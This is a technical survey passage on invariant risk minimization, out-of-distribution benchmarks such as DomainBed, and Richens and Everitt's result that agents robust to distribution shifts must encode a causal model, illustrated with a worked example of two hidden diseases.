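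Continuity alone is not enough. Suppose the environments depend on a single setting that runs from 0 to 1. Only the reliability of colour changes up to 0.25, and only the reliability of shape changes after that. Shape would look invariant even across infinitely many training environments from the first quarter of the range. An analytic family of environments cannot change so abruptly, but a learner usually cannot check that its future environments belong to such a family.

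### Searching for an invariant set

When the causes are among p measured predictors, a learner can in principle test all 2^p subsets, but this becomes impractical as p grows. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two environments, even when the covariances in both are known exactly. An algorithm that always answered this question in polynomial time could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

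The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into a regression problem. A 3SAT formula consists of k clauses such as "v1 or v2 or not v3", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Seven of the eight possible assignments to a clause's three variables satisfy it. For each clause, Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each of these seven assignments. They then add one extra predictor, for a total of d = 7k + 1.

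In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and have covariance 1 with Y. Every regression therefore gives each of its predictors a coefficient of 1, and an invariant set must do the same in the second environment. The covariances there are as follows:

- Each predictor has variance 5d.
- Two assignments have covariance 1 if they contradict each other or belong to the same clause, and 0 otherwise.
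- Each assignment has covariance 1/2 with the extra predictor and 5d + 1/2 with Y.
- The extra predictor has covariance 5d + k/2 with Y.

For all coefficients to equal 1, the covariance of each predictor in the set with Y must equal the sum of its covariances with all members of the set, including its own variance. For an assignment, this sum can reach the required 5d + 1/2 only if the set contains the extra predictor and no conflicting assignment. For the extra predictor, the sum can reach the required 5d + k/2 only if the set contains exactly k assignments. An invariant set therefore picks one assignment for each clause without contradictions, and these assignments solve the formula. Conversely, each solution gives an invariant set.

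This exact match also shows that the problem can be hard even when there are few invariant sets to choose from. 3SAT remains hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, when the formula has at most one solution. The corresponding regression problem has at most one non-empty invariant set and satisfies the identification condition of Fan and colleagues, so two environments determine the answer, but finding it is still hard.

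Gu and colleagues show that even getting reasonably close to the coefficients of an invariant set is NP-hard. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods often select the wrong variables but still predict well. The problem remains hard under ICP's stricter definition of invariance, or when wrong sets give clearly different regressions in the two environments. Adding environments in which the predictors are uncorrelated does not make the worst case easier.

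NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that works for every pair of environments, but it is a worst-case result. The covariances in the proof encode a logic puzzle and may have little in common with those of genes or stock prices.

### A cheaper search with an extra assumption

Gu and colleagues also propose a method that examines only small sets. For each predictor j, it considers every set of at most k predictors that contains j, and finds the one whose regression changes least between environments. The size of that change becomes a penalty w_j on using the predictor. The method then minimizes

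average squared error + γ · Σ_j w_j · |β_j|

With 100 predictors and k = 2, the method has to examine 5,050 sets instead of about 10^30. A predictor gets no penalty if it belongs to a small invariant set, meaning one with at most k predictors, and a positive penalty if its relation to Y is unstable in every small set. If every direct cause belongs to a small invariant set and the condition of Fan and colleagues holds, then with unlimited data and a large enough γ, the method recovers the causal coefficients exactly.

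This extra assumption holds for k = 1 if the causes are uncorrelated, because the regression on each cause alone is then invariant. It may also hold if the environments leave all direct and indirect causes of Y undisturbed. But if a cause looks stable only in combination with many others, the method wrongly penalizes it. Raising k to the number of causes solves this but brings back the heavy computation of the full search.

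A smaller γ gives a compromise between the causal rule and the most accurate one. In one of the paper's examples, X1 causes Y, and X2 and X3 are effects of Y. The coefficient for predicting Y from X2 alone falls from 1.33 to 1 between environments, and the coefficient for X3 falls from 1.33 to 0.5. X3 therefore receives the heavier penalty, while X1 receives none. With a moderate γ, the model still makes some use of X2 and X3, which improves predictions in new environments as long as their relation to Y doesn't change too much.

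Gu and colleagues tested the method on the daily returns of 100 large American companies. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose γ on the next 200 days, and measured accuracy in four later periods of 100 days. For the returns of American Tower, a property company, the method explained an average of 13 percent of the variance in the worst period. The best of four competing methods explained 5 percent, and the other three did worse than always predicting zero. For a second property company, the method explained 5 percent, and all four competitors did worse than predicting zero. The method's predictions held up better over time, but this doesn't show that it found causes, because nobody knows the true causes of these returns and the researchers chose γ based on accuracy.

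### Exact invariance in a finite sample

An environment's sample never matches its true distribution exactly, so even the right rule looks slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25 percent of the time. They then change these rates slightly, as sampling would, to 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent. The best coefficients on shape become 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no nonzero coefficient is optimal in all three. Linear IRM then accepts only the rule that always predicts zero.

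IRMv1 is more tolerant because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. With a small λ, it gives similar results for the exact and the altered probabilities, but as λ grows, it suddenly switches to predicting zero on the altered ones. A learner should therefore increase λ only as the data grows, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

A less extreme form of the same error is to discard only some of the invariant features, which *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance". A penalty may remove weaker invariant features as if they were spurious and leave a subset that predicts equally well in the training environments. The resulting rule uses no spurious features, but it may still fail in a new environment where the missing features matter.

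*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much data IRM needs when the inputs are a linear mixture of stable and spurious features. The version of IRM it analyzes accepts any rule whose invariance penalty is below a small number ε. With sufficiently diverse environments, a number of observations proportional to 1/ε² brings the learned coefficients within √ε of the invariant ones. Halving that distance therefore takes 16 times as much data.

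If Y has the same relation to all the inputs in every environment, ERM and IRM approach the same rule at a similar rate. If some features are spurious, ERM approaches the wrong rule, and more observations from the same environments don't help. IRM's guarantee, however, requires both a lot of data and many environments. The number of environments has to grow with the number of inputs n, or in proportion to n^p if Y is a polynomial of degree p in the stable features. With ten inputs and a cubic relation, the guarantee would require on the order of 1,000 environments.

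### Models that fit every training example

Modern neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, and may still predict well on new data from the same distribution. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that a perfect fit can prevent a model from learning the invariant rule. They study linear classification with one spurious direction and two environments, which are enough for this problem when data is unlimited.

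Given the label y, the inputs are Gaussian with mean

y · μ_c + y · θ · μ_s

where μ_c is the invariant signal, μ_s is the spurious signal, and θ depends on the environment. The inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate for any θ between −1 and 1.

For any two sample sizes above 65, Wald and colleagues show that there are versions of this problem with the following properties:

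- A two-stage method that does not have to fit every example learns a classifier with a robust error as small as desired, with probability at least 99 percent.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training example correctly, again with probability at least 99 percent.
- Any method whose classifier fits every training example by more than a small margin has a robust error of at least 50 percent, with the same probability.

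The reason is that in so many dimensions, the noise makes any two examples nearly perpendicular. The learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so fitting an example depends mainly on giving it enough positive weight. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Each example from the first environment adds some of the spurious signal to the classifier, and nothing from the second environment cancels it. If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the invariant one, it dominates the classifier.

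In these problems, an invariant classifier fits all the data, but many spurious classifiers fit equally well, and no algorithm can reliably determine from the available sample which one is invariant. The theorem does not apply if the spurious correlation is clearly reversed in a large second environment, because examples from that environment can then cancel the spurious signal from the first.

The result covers only linear classifiers, but Wald and colleagues think methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. In their simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features fit the training data perfectly, so the theorem applies to them. An invariance penalty helps little if a model can satisfy it by memorizing the examples.

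### Experiments in which the causal answer is known

The most direct way to test a method is to generate data from known equations and check whether the method recovers the coefficients. In the original IRM experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues used ten causes and ten effects of Y, with three training environments whose noise levels were 0.2, 2 and 5. They tested eight versions of the problem, which differed in whether the learner saw the variables or a mixture of them, whether a hidden variable affected them all, and whether the changing noise was in Y or in its effects.

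IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, usually by a factor of ten or more over ERM. ICP gave the effects little weight, but it also rejected most of the causes. Theorem 9 would require at least 13 environments for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, so IRM did well with far fewer than the theorem requires. However, the researchers used the third environment to choose the penalty's strength.

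*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses two environments and varies how much they differ. The noise level is 0.2 in the first environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the second. Every method made larger errors as the two levels became more similar, and IRMv1 was affected most. A modified version that extrapolates its penalty beyond the observed environments reduced error by up to 72 percent in the causal coefficients and up to 56 percent in the non-causal ones. It also did better than IRMv1 with more environments that differed little from each other.

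The coloured digits test only whether a network relies on shape or on colour. In the original experiment, ERM was right on 87 percent of the training images and 17 percent of the test images, where the link between colour and label is reversed. IRM scored 71 and 67 percent. A network that saw only grey images reached 73 percent on the test images, close to the 75 percent that is the most that shape alone allows. Since the researchers built the data and know that only the link between colour and label changes, IRM's test accuracy is evidence that it learned to use shape.

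However, they chose IRM's settings partly by performance in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks with random settings, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss. But the network that looked best in the training environments did worse on the test images than always predicting zero. They also ran the version with α = 0.1, where theory predicts IRMv1 does worse than ERM. The two methods did about equally well, although the predicted disadvantage appeared more clearly in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

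Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of the task, using from 1,000 to 60,000 images. In one version, the label depends on shape in the same way in every environment, and colour adds no information once the shape is known. ERM and IRM did about equally well on this version, as the paper's theory predicts. In the original version, and in two where colour depends wholly or partly on whether the label is wrong, ERM did badly however many images it had. IRM did better, but its error rate was still 45 percent when colour depended only on whether the label was wrong. ERM's was 70 percent, and the best invariant rule's was 25 percent. Random guessing gives 50 percent, so IRM had mostly stopped relying on colour in the wrong way but had learned little from shape.

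### Benchmarks that measure only accuracy

Researchers usually cannot check which features of real images are causal, so they measure accuracy in an environment the learner has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the influential early comparison, which tested nine learning methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

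They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods at the time. The table gives ERM's average accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of the improvement over earlier results may come from a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also changed the training images at random, for example by cropping them or altering their colours, which can imitate some of the differences between environments.

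The result is weak evidence about whether IRM can find causal structure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven datasets, all except the coloured digits, the environments change what the images look like but probably not how an image determines its label. When the relation between image and label is stable, ERM and IRM should learn the same rule given enough data, so even a perfect invariance method would have no clear advantage.

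DomainBed also drew attention to the problem of choosing a method's settings. A common approach is to set aside some data from each training environment and pick the settings with the highest accuracy on it. For the coloured digits, this would select the rule that uses colour, because ERM scores 87 percent and IRM 71 percent. An alternative is to leave out one training environment at a time and test on it. This favours stable rules but leaves one fewer environment for training, so a learner with just enough environments to identify the answer may then have too few. With two training environments, for example, only one would remain, and invariance can't be tested with one.

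More recent results on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, follow the same pattern. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) reports average accuracies of 77.4 percent for ERM and 77.7 and 78.7 percent for two methods that make features similar across environments. Strengthening the penalty in the paper's own method did not improve accuracy on the unseen collection. Models that did better on the training collections also tended to do better on the unseen one. The opposite is true for the coloured digits, because using colour helps in training but hurts in the test. VLCS seems to contain no spurious feature that reverses in this way, so a model doesn't have to avoid one to do well on it.

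The number of environments needed for accurate prediction may differ from the number needed to identify causes, because a learner can predict well across a range of environments without knowing which features are causes. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) characterizes the number needed for prediction by a quantity it calls the "domain shattering dimension".

Some methods do not look for an invariant rule. *Context is Environment* (2023) proposes in-context learning, in which a model that predicts the next item in a sequence adapts to the examples it has just seen. Such a model could learn how the best rule varies between environments and adjust to each new one. In the example where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, a few hundred values of X1 would show whether its variance is closer to 10 or 20, and therefore how to weight X1 and X2. The model would be far more accurate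 than the causal rule, at least until an intervention changed the equation for X2.

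## Does low regret under every shift force an agent to learn the causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent adapts its decisions successfully to a large enough set of changes in its environment, those decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of that environment. This set of changes may be far larger than the set of training environments. But if the agent learns its policy from training data alone, those data and its built-in assumptions must already identify the model.

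### The decision problem

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment. The environment is a set of variables, each with finitely many possible values, that follow a causal model. A utility function assigns the outcome a score based on the decision and some of these variables. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision given what it observes.

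A distribution shift is a change in the environment between training and use, which here means an intervention on one or more variables. The agent's regret under a shift is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. An observer sees which policy the agent adopts under each shift and tries to work out the causal model. For this to succeed, Richens and Everitt assume the following:

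- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but steering a robot does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were best for every distribution of the variables, the agent would never need to change its behaviour.
- The observer knows the utility function and the list of environment variables, which includes all their common causes.
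- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe.

Richens and Everitt expected that the first assumption could be dropped. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to decisions that affect the environment.

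The fourth assumption makes the agent's task easier. An agent that does well without knowing the shift could do just as well knowing it, by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the setup unnatural because real agents must detect shifts through senses that are part of the environment. This limits how well the theorem describes real agents but does not affect the proof. An agent that observed nothing and did not know the shift would have to make the same decision under every shift, so it could not meet the last assumption.

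### Local interventions and mixtures

A local intervention applies a function f to a variable's own value, whatever the values of the other variables. If the variable would have taken the value v′, it takes f(v′) instead. Its new distribution given its parents is

P(v | parents; intervention) = sum of P(v′ | parents) over all v′ with f(v′) = v

A hard intervention is the special case where f is constant. Other choices of f add 3 to a variable or swap the values 0 and 1. If Y equals 0 with probability 0.8 when X is 0, then swapping Y's values reduces this probability to 0.2, but Y still depends on X.

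Richens and Everitt use local interventions because an observer can describe them without knowing the causal graph. Describing other soft interventions can require knowing the graph. For example, an intervention that makes Y depend on X is impossible if Y causes X, because it would create a cycle.

A mixture is an intervention chosen at random from several, with fixed probabilities. The resulting distribution is the average of the distributions the interventions would produce separately, weighted by those probabilities. For instance, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of interventions that each add a fixed amount. Mixtures can produce any joint distribution of the environment variables, since an experimenter could fix all the variables to values drawn from that distribution. Low regret under all mixtures is therefore a very demanding requirement.

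Richens and Everitt also count hiding some of the agent's inputs as a local intervention. The objection in the Alignment Forum post is that holding an input constant would also change everything else the variable affects. The proof does hide inputs, so it is safer to assume separately that the agent still has low regret when some of its inputs are hidden.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents with no regret. For almost all decision problems that meet the assumptions, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph over all the utility's ancestors and their joint distribution. These ancestors include variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a symptom that helps a doctor choose a treatment but does not otherwise affect the outcome. The result does not cover variables that have no influence on the utility.

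The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the variance of Y but expected utility depends only on the mean of Y. No shift in that variable would change the best decision.

Theorem 2 allows regret of up to δ. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model, in which the error in each probability grows linearly with δ for small δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows.

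Theorem 3 proves the converse. An exact causal model is enough to calculate the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility function of the same variables, which was already well known. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret grows linearly with ε.

Together, the theorems mean that low regret under all these shifts requires the same information as an approximate causal model. It is surprising that the agent's decision reveals so much, because causal discovery methods usually measure the responses of many variables to an intervention. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that this information covers the effects of interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, belong to the third level.

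### Recovering a model from one decision

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with two diseases, X and Y, that a doctor can't observe. Suppose the doctor must either withhold a painkiller (decision 0) or give it (decision 1). The following numbers are how much better it is to withhold the painkiller than to give it.

| Disease X | Disease Y | Advantage of decision 0 over decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
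| absent (0) | absent (0) | 1 |
| absent (0) | present (1) | −1 |
| present (1) | absent (0) | 0.5 |
| present (1) | present (1) | −0.5 |

The observer knows this table, but not how common the diseases are or whether one causes the other. The doctor always makes the best decision for the population as a whole.

Suppose first that an intervention cures everyone of X, which we write as do(X=0). The expected advantage of decision 0 is then

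P(Y=0) · 1 + P(Y=1) · (−1) = 2 · P(Y=0) − 1

The doctor withholds the painkiller, so the observer learns that this number is positive, but not how large it is. To measure it, the observer mixes do(X=0) with do(X=0, Y=1), under which nobody has X and everyone has Y. The advantage under the second intervention is −1, whatever the causal relations between the diseases. If do(X=0) has weight q in the mixture and advantage a, the overall advantage is

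q · a − (1 − q)

The doctor switches decisions where this equals zero. If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then a = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, so P(Y=0) = 0.8. The observer repeats this for the other three interventions that fix one disease.

| Intervention | Mixed with | Weight of the intervention at the switch | Its advantage | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | do(X=0, Y=1) | 0.625 | 0.6 | P(Y=0) = 0.8 |
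| do(X=1) | do(X=1, Y=0) | 0.714 | −0.2 | P(Y=0) = 0.3 |
| do(Y=0) | do(X=0, Y=1) | 0.556 | 0.8 | P(X=0) = 0.6 |
| do(Y=1) | do(X=0, Y=0) | 0.556 | −0.8 | P(X=0) = 0.6 |

Setting X changes the probability of Y, so X affects Y. Y does not affect X, because setting Y leaves the probability of X at 0.6. The observer now has the whole causal model without having seen any patient's diseases.

### Working backwards from the utility

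In larger problems, some variables affect the utility only through others. The proof then starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back to their causes.

Suppose, for example, that the advantage of decision 0 is 1 if Y is absent and −1 if Y is present, regardless of X. The observer can still use do(X=0) and do(X=1) to find that Y is absent with probability 0.8 or 0.3, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.6 or −0.4. Without any intervention on either disease, the advantage is therefore

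0.6 · P(X=0) − 0.4 · P(X=1) = P(X=0) − 0.4

If the observer mixes this undisturbed population with do(Y=1), the doctor switches when the undisturbed population has weight 0.833. The advantage in the undisturbed population is 0.2, so P(X=0) is again 0.6.

In general, the observer follows a causal path back from the utility and fixes all variables not on the path. The probabilities closer to the utility are already known, so each switching point gives an equation with one unknown. For a variable with ten possible values, the observer needs a non-hard local intervention that leaves one value unchanged and maps the other nine to a single alternative, so only one probability is unknown.

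The observer finds a variable's parents by changing each of the other variables in turn while keeping the rest of them fixed. The ones that alter the variable's distribution are its parents.

### How many shifts the procedure uses

If there are n binary variables and all of them affect the utility directly, the procedure in the disease example uses

n · 2^(n−1)

hard interventions, because it measures each variable under every setting of the other n − 1. That is 4 interventions for two variables and 5,120 for ten. Each also requires a search over mixtures. If the agent is optimal, the observer can locate a switch to within 0.001 by halving the interval ten times, so ten variables would take about 51,200 mixtures. Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead tries random weights and estimates the switching point from how often the agent chooses each decision. With 1,000 random weights, the standard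 error is about 0.015 in the first row of the table.

These counts are for one procedure, and Richens and Everitt do not prove that fewer shifts would fail. Even in the disease example, one of the four interventions is unnecessary. Once the observer knows that X affects Y, Y can't affect X because the graph has no cycles, so do(Y=1) adds nothing to do(Y=0). With ten binary variables that have at most two parents each, the model contains at most 40 separate probabilities, so most of the 5,120 interventions would measure the same probabilities again. An experimenter who could measure all ten variables directly would need only four of Eberhardt and colleagues' experiments to find the graph.

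### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.08, with utility measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first mixture, the advantage of decision 0 is 1.6q − 1. The doctor can make the wrong decision only when this is between −0.08 and 0.08, or when q is between 0.575 and 0.675. The observer's estimate of P(Y=0) could then be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.87, instead of exactly 0.8. If the maximum regret is 0.04, the range is 0.77 to 0.83, so halving the maximum regret roughly halves the error.

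The observer adds an arrow to the graph only if the error bounds under two settings of the possible cause don't overlap. The effect of X on Y is large enough to detect at a regret of 0.08. But if curing X raised P(Y=0) only from 0.78 to 0.80, the observer would miss the arrow from X to Y. The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows, but it can lack real arrows whose effects are small compared with the regret.

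*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a companion to the Alignment Forum post, identifies three further assumptions that the proof of Theorem 2 seems to make without stating them:

- The agent does not choose its decisions at random.
- The limit on regret holds for each observation the agent might make, not just on average.
- As the mixture changes, the agent switches between decisions in the same pattern as an optimal agent, only at slightly different points.

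The second assumption makes no difference in the disease example, because the doctor observes nothing. The third is also unnecessary there if the observer tries random weights. Even if the doctor switched back and forth between 0.575 and 0.675, the estimated switching point would still lie in that range. The first assumption matters because a doctor who randomizes could make mistakes at any mixture and distort the estimate. Even where a mistake loses the full 1 point of utility, the doctor could make it 8 percent of the time without exceeding a regret of 0.08.

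Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments with two binary variables and a binary decision, choosing the direction of the arrow, the probabilities and the utilities at random. The simulated agent chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret limit. When the limit was 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the decisions before any shift, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90 percent of environments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the disease example, that limit would be 0.084, close to the regret of 0.08 considered above.

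The average error appeared to grow more slowly than linearly with the regret, so the linear worst case may be pessimistic for typical environments. But Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' decisions from the true model instead of training the agents on data. The simulation therefore tests how well an observer can recover a model from a robust agent, not whether training produces such an agent.

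### From success to training data

The shifts counted in the theorems are those on which an agent succeeds, whether or not it has seen them. The theorems apply however the agent acquired its policies. Richens and Everitt also derive a consequence for training. If a training method reliably turns data into policies with no regret under every shift, the data must determine the causal model, because the data determine the policies and the policies determine the model. If the regret is small rather than zero, the same argument shows that the data must determine an approximate model.

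The disease example shows what goes wrong when they don't. If X causes Y with the probabilities found above, 48 percent of the undisturbed population have neither disease, 12 percent have only X, 12 percent have only Y, and 28 percent have both. The following model, in which Y causes X, gives exactly the same percentages:

P(Y=0) = 0.6

P(X=0 | Y=0) = 0.8 and P(X=0 | Y=1) = 0.3

Suppose a doctor who has learned from this population's records moves to a ward where an intervention has given everyone X. If X causes Y, giving the painkiller is better by 0.2. If Y causes X, the share of patients without Y is still 60 percent, and withholding the painkiller is better by 0.1. The records fit both models, so the doctor can't tell from them which decision is right. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new environments.

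Partial data from a shifted environment can solve this problem. Suppose the doctor also has records of X alone from a population that has been cured of Y. If X causes Y, 60 percent of these people are free of X, and if Y causes X, 80 percent are. The doctor can therefore tell which disease causes the other.

Built-in assumptions can also supply causal knowledge that the data don't. If an agent's designer correctly assumed that X causes Y, the agent would need no evidence for it. Richens and Everitt leave open what kind of assumptions an agent uses, because neural networks may have useful built-in tendencies that nobody could express as a causal graph. Together, the assumptions and the data must rule out every model that would require different decisions under some shift. An agent might guess right in one environment, but a method that relied on such guesses would fail in another environment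 that produced the same data.

In slides about the paper, Richens and Everitt give the example of an AI medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. In the training data, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is a sign of disease. The assistant then advises someone who always takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. To handle this shift, it must have learned that illness leads people to take painkillers, not the other way round.

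Limits on causal discovery therefore also limit what training can achieve. If a set of experiments doesn't determine the direction of an arrow, an agent trained only on those experiments can't reliably achieve low regret under every shift. Richens and Everitt don't calculate how many training environments this takes, and their slides list the concrete implications for data as future work.

In this argument, training data means everything the agent learns from, including data it collects after a shift. In the disease example, the doctor could try both decisions after each shift and keep the one that works better. The doctor would not need to know that X and Y exist, but the observer could still recover the causal model from the decisions the doctor settles on, because the information would come from the shifted environments. Richens and Everitt therefore restrict their main conclusion about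 agents to those that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and a description of the shift.

### What it means to have learned a model

The Alignment Forum post objects that the term "world model" in the paper's title is misleading. Saying that an agent has a world model normally means that some internal part of it represents the world and that it consults this part when deciding, but the theorems concern only behaviour. The post compares them to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes a utility function, whether or not it represents that function anywhere.

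A simple agent shows that the objection is correct. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Two variables have 16 combinations. An agent could store the advantage of decision 0 under each combination and take the weighted average for any mixture. It would always make the best decision, and the observer could recover the causal model from its behaviour, but the agent would contain only a list of 16 numbers and a rule for averaging them.

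Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make a similar point about tic-tac-toe. A lookup table could predict every board position from the sequence of moves, but they think calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. Their definition requires a simple mapping from a network's internal state to features of the world, with further conditions to rule out trivial cases, such as a mapping that works just as well on the raw input.

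Richens and Everitt's claim is narrower than their title. They say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which is true of the list of 16 numbers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals, but states that it does not show how an agent uses the model encoded in its policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the world an optimal policy contains and does not address how that information is structured.

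The narrower claim is still substantive, because the recovered model must be true of the actual environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that classical representation theorems assign an agent whatever beliefs would explain its choices, and that even a random policy can be explained this way. Low regret rules out such cases. Consider a doctor who wrongly believes that Y causes X, with the probabilities given above. In the first mixture, this doctor would switch at a weight of 0.833 instead of 0.625, and the observer's procedure would return the doctor's false model. But the doctor would also have a regret of 0.2 when everyone has X. The procedure finds the true model only if the agent has low regret, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves for a related setting that without this premise, a recovered model may only rationalize the agent's behaviour.

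Storing the answers separately becomes impractical for larger problems. With ten binary variables, the list would need about a million entries, one for each combination of local interventions. A causal model of the same variables needs at most 1,023 probabilities, and at most 40 if each variable has no more than two parents. An agent with limited memory or training data therefore has a good reason to use something like a causal model internally, although the theorems do not require it.

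Testing whether a particular agent does so requires experiments on its internal workings. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activations represented the state of the board. When researchers changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for positions outside its training distribution. This is evidence that the network uses the representation, which accurate predictions alone could not show.

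## How much causal structure does success on fewer shifts force?

An agent that succeeds under fewer shifts can know less about its environment, and how much less depends on which shifts remain. Richens and Everitt assume an agent that succeeds under every mixture of local interventions. They expect that success under smaller sets of shifts also requires some causal knowledge, but leave open which smaller sets would require all of it. Later papers vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. An agent that achieves enough goals must know what its own actions do, but it may not know how the other variables affect one another.

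### Removing shifts from the disease example

In the earlier example of the doctor and two hidden diseases, 60 percent of people are normally free of X, and X lowers the share free of Y from 80 to 30 percent. The utilities then give the following advantages.

| Population | Advantage of withholding the painkiller |
|---|---|
| undisturbed | 0.28 |
| nobody has X | 0.6 |
| everyone has X | −0.2 |
| nobody has Y | 0.8 |
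| everyone has Y | −0.8 |

An observer who sees the doctor's decision only in the undisturbed population can infer just that the first number is positive. A doctor who always withheld the painkiller would do equally well there without knowing that either disease exists.

Suppose instead that the doctor succeeds when nobody has X, when everyone has X, and in all mixtures of these two populations. The doctor withholds the painkiller when nobody has X and gives it when everyone does. With these utilities, withholding is better only if more than half the population is free of Y, so the change of decision shows that X affects Y. The doctor switches when the population without X makes up a quarter of the mixture, so the advantage of withholding in that population is three times the advantage of giving the painkiller in the other. The observer can't tell how large either advantage is. The share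 of people free of Y might fall from 80 to 40 percent when everyone gets X, or only from 53 to 49 percent.

These two populations also don't show how common X normally is, because X is set for everyone in both. The observer can find this out by mixing the undisturbed population with the one in which everyone has X. The doctor then switches when the undisturbed population has weight 0.417. That weight has the same effect as a weight of 0.25 on the population without X, so 0.25/0.417, or 60 percent, of undisturbed people must be free of X. The strength of X's effect on Y remains unknown.

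Whether a changed decision implies an arrow depends on the utilities. Suppose withholding the painkiller had an advantage of 1 for patients with neither disease, −0.5 for those with only Y, 0.5 for those with only X and −1 for those with both. If half the population had Y regardless of X, the doctor would still withhold the painkiller when nobody has X and give it when everyone does. X would then change the decision by changing the value of the painkiller, without affecting Y.

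When the shifts intervene only on Y, with the original utilities, withholding is always better if nobody has Y and worse if everyone does, so the observer learns only from the point where the doctor switches. The doctor switches at equal weights, which shows that X is equally common in both populations and that Y therefore does not affect X. But the observer can't tell whether X affects Y, even after adding the undisturbed population, because all three advantages would be the same if 67.5 percent of people were free of Y regardless of X. The doctor therefore doesn't need to know how X affects Y to handle these shifts.

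Interventions on one disease at a time can still be enough if they cover both. The observer learns from the shifts in X that 60 percent of people are free of X, so the advantage when nobody has Y must be 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. The observer can use this number to work out the other advantages. If the observer mixes the population in which nobody has Y with the one in which everyone has X, the doctor switches when the second has weight 0.8, so the advantage when everyone has X is −0.2. The advantage when nobody has X is −3 times that, or 0.6. The observer now has the whole causal model from four populations and their mixtures, and none of the four fixes both diseases.

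### Which links a small regret hides

If the doctor is allowed some regret, the observer can miss a weak causal link, and the doctor may not need to know about that link.

In the earlier case, the share of people free of Y is 0.8 when nobody has X and 0.78 when everyone does. A doctor who assumes 0.8 in both cases misjudges the advantage by at most 0.02 under any mixture. The doctor chooses wrongly only when the true advantage is smaller than that, so the regret never exceeds 0.02. No procedure could then prove that the doctor knows about the link.

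The observer needs a larger effect to be sure of finding it. Richens and Everitt show that the observed switching point can be anywhere from 1 − δ/Δ to 1 + δ/Δ times the true one, where δ is the maximum regret and Δ is the size of the advantage in the observer's comparison population. The table applies their bounds to the disease example, where 80 percent of people are free of Y when nobody has X and a smaller share are when everyone does.

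| Maximum regret | Smallest effect of X on Y that the observer is sure to detect |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.17 |

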